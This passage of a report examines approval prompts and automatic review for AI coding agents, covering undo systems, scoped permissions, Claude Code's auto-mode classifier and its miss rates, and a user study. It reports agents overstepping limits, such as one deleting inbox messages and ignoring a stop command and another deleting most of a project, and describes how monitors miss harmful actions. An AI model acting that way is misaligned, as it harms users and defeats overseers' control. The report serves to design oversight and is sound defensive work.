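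Letting users undo actions can also replace asking for approval. YoloFS, the file system by Zhong and colleagues that holds changes until the user accepts them, asks in advance only about irreversible actions. For example, an agent can build a program without permission, but if a script hidden in the build tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS blocks the attempt and asks the user about that file. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it, and users had to step in less.

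The researchers also gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes appeared to fit the goal, so the user would have to catch them in the final review. That review is also an approval prompt, and people may accept a long list of changes as reflexively as they accept a command. One well-chosen question at that point would take much less effort than a question before every change.

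#### Whole plans

A reviewer can approve a plan once instead of each step. Wang and colleagues note that one request to restructure a login system can trigger dozens of approval prompts. People may also examine a plan more critically than a single command, which would fit the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code.

But an approved plan limits the agent only if software enforces it. In a case Yan cites, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A plan should therefore include limits that software can check, such as which folders the agent may change, who may receive files and how much it may spend. The reviewer then needs another prompt only if the agent tries to exceed a limit.

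#### Earlier consent

"Always allow" buttons reuse an earlier decision, often too broadly. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who lets an agent search for price information in a sales folder. If the permission covers every use of the search tool, the agent can later search the user's entire home folder without asking.

Their system, ConLeash, records four things about each action: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. When ConLeash prompts the user for permission, the user can choose its scope, such as one file or the whole sales folder. Later actions within that scope go ahead without a prompt, and actions beyond it trigger a new one. On 984 recorded or constructed sequences of actions, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless actions without a prompt and caught 99.4% of actions that went too far.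 In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions.

These results measure how well the software enforces limits, not how well people choose them. In a study, 16 participants granted limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with an ordinary prompt. The paper does not report whether they approved fewer harmful actions.

Standing permissions are a good place for an attention-forcing task, because one careless click can authorize hundreds of later actions. They are also common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

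### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic review, was the starting mode of interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Rules written by the user or the company come first. A deny rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
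2. Actions that only read or search go ahead, and so do actions covered by a narrow "allow" rule.
3. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might argue for a bad action, or the results from tools, which might contain planted instructions.
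5. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
6. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
7. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer approach. It often finds one, or asks the user for permission.
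8. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick decision alone and for the whole process:

| | Quick decision alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
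| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

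In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which did not clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. An intent check would work well here because the user could have clarified the request in seconds.

A classifier can also help choose which actions a person sees. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful. At the error rates for ordinary and overeager actions, the whole process would flag about 5 actions in every 1,000, and about one in six of those would be harmful. If a check worked as well on flagged actions as the phishing tasks did on links, it would be worthwhile whenever a harmful action would set work back by more than about 8 minutes. But people would never see the harmful actions that the classifier missed. Anthropic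 still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on.

### Do people take more care when they see fewer prompts?

Yan's August 2026 study provides some evidence that people who see fewer prompts do not read them more carefully. Its 113 participants all supervised the same simulated day, which included seven overreaching actions (those beyond the user's request). One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the 10 actions that an AI reviewer had not already allowed. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

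| | Asked about every action | AI review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions carried out, with or without a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came up.

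The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the 40.3%, because people who strongly objected to a type of action could choose "never" and avoid being asked about it. Those who still got the prompt were probably more willing to approve. The bottom row of the table avoids this problem by counting all seven overreaching actions for every participant. On that measure, the difference narrows from 26.5 percentage points to 20.1, so who got the prompt explains only part of the gap.

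Another weakness is that 19 of the 35 people who set their own rules joined after random assignment had stopped. The gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, when Yan analyzed only the people recruited before then. But that comparison includes just 16 people with their own rules, and its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

The AI-review group provides a cleaner test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful, because everyone in it saw all seven overreaching actions. Those actions made up seven of their ten prompts, compared with seven of eighteen for people who were asked about everything. The AI-review group still approved slightly more of the overreaching actions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

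The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether fewer prompts would keep people attentive over months of work. It also can't explain why people with their own rules approved so much. They may have felt protected by their rules, or taken "ask" to mean that an action was probably acceptable.

Choosing "ask" is therefore not necessarily cautious. None of the tasks required access to private information, so "never" would have blocked all such access without interfering with the tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If nobody should ever take an action, a team should block it instead of relying on a prompt.

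### When friction leads people to turn prompts off

An attention-forcing task could do more harm than good if it makes people turn prompts off. If a task lowered the unsafe approval rate from 55% to 35% among people who kept using it, and those who turned prompts off let every harmful action through, the benefit would disappear once 31% of reviewers turned them off. The real threshold is probably higher, because the people most likely to turn prompts off were probably already approving nearly everything.

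The 290 reports Zhong and colleagues analyzed show that people remove protections that get in their way. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports, most often because users had turned on automatic approval. One user disabled an agent's delete protection so it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes can also frustrate users. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, some harnesses offer to run the command outside it, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

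These reports can't show how often friction makes people remove protections, or how much more harm follows when they do. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, but 25% of Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, so the setting may not be much more common among the reports than in ordinary use. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the comparison is rough. The reports also don't show how people would react to an attention-forcing task, which is more annoying than a click but could appear far less often.

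A team should give people who tire of prompts a safer alternative to turning off every protection. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. A team can use auto mode for routine actions and write "ask" rules for the few that need a person. It should also write deny rules for actions that nobody should take, since Anthropic says these rules apply even when a user has bypassed permissions.

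### A rule for choosing actions

An action should get an attention-forcing task if it is hard to undo, could do serious harm, and depends on something the reviewer knows but the software does not. A team can apply this rule in four steps:

1. Let software handle anything that a written rule already settles. It should block forbidden actions and allow those within agreed limits.
2. Let the agent take actions that someone can easily undo, provided that someone will notice the mistake in time. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The unnoticed cases were typically silent leaks of passwords or keys, which nobody can undo anyway.
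3. Estimate the harm and compare it with the cost of the check. Anthropic grades harm from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for permanent damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A team could use a similar scale and start with actions that score 7 or more.
4. Find a question that the reviewer can answer and the software can't. If there isn't one, the team should block the action, confine it to a sandbox or send it to someone who knows more. Anthropic takes this approach with Claude Cowork, which has fixed limits because its users can't be expected to judge shell commands.

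Here is how the rule might apply to some common actions:

| Proposed action | Can someone undo it? | What the reviewer knows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests in a sandbox | Usually | Nothing that would help | Allow |
| Edit a file in the project | Yes, with version control | Whether the change is right | Allow, and review later |
| Send report.csv to the auditor | No | What the auditor should receive | Use an intent check |
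| Cancel a job on a shared computer | Often not without losing work | Which job they meant | Use an intent check |
| Run an unfamiliar script | Depends on the script | Often nothing | Use a sandbox, and ask if it needs to go outside |
| Send a password to an unknown website | No | No good reason to allow it | Block |

Some actions that meet all three conditions happen too often to check every time. If an agent sends the same auditor 40 files a day, the reviewer could specify once that the auditor should receive only summary totals. The software would then prompt the reviewer again only if the recipient changed or a file contained anything else.

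Attackers may learn which actions get a check and use others instead. To guard against this, a team can occasionally check a random few of the actions that normally go ahead without one, and include such actions in its seeded tests. If any prove harmful, the team should add that type of action to the list.
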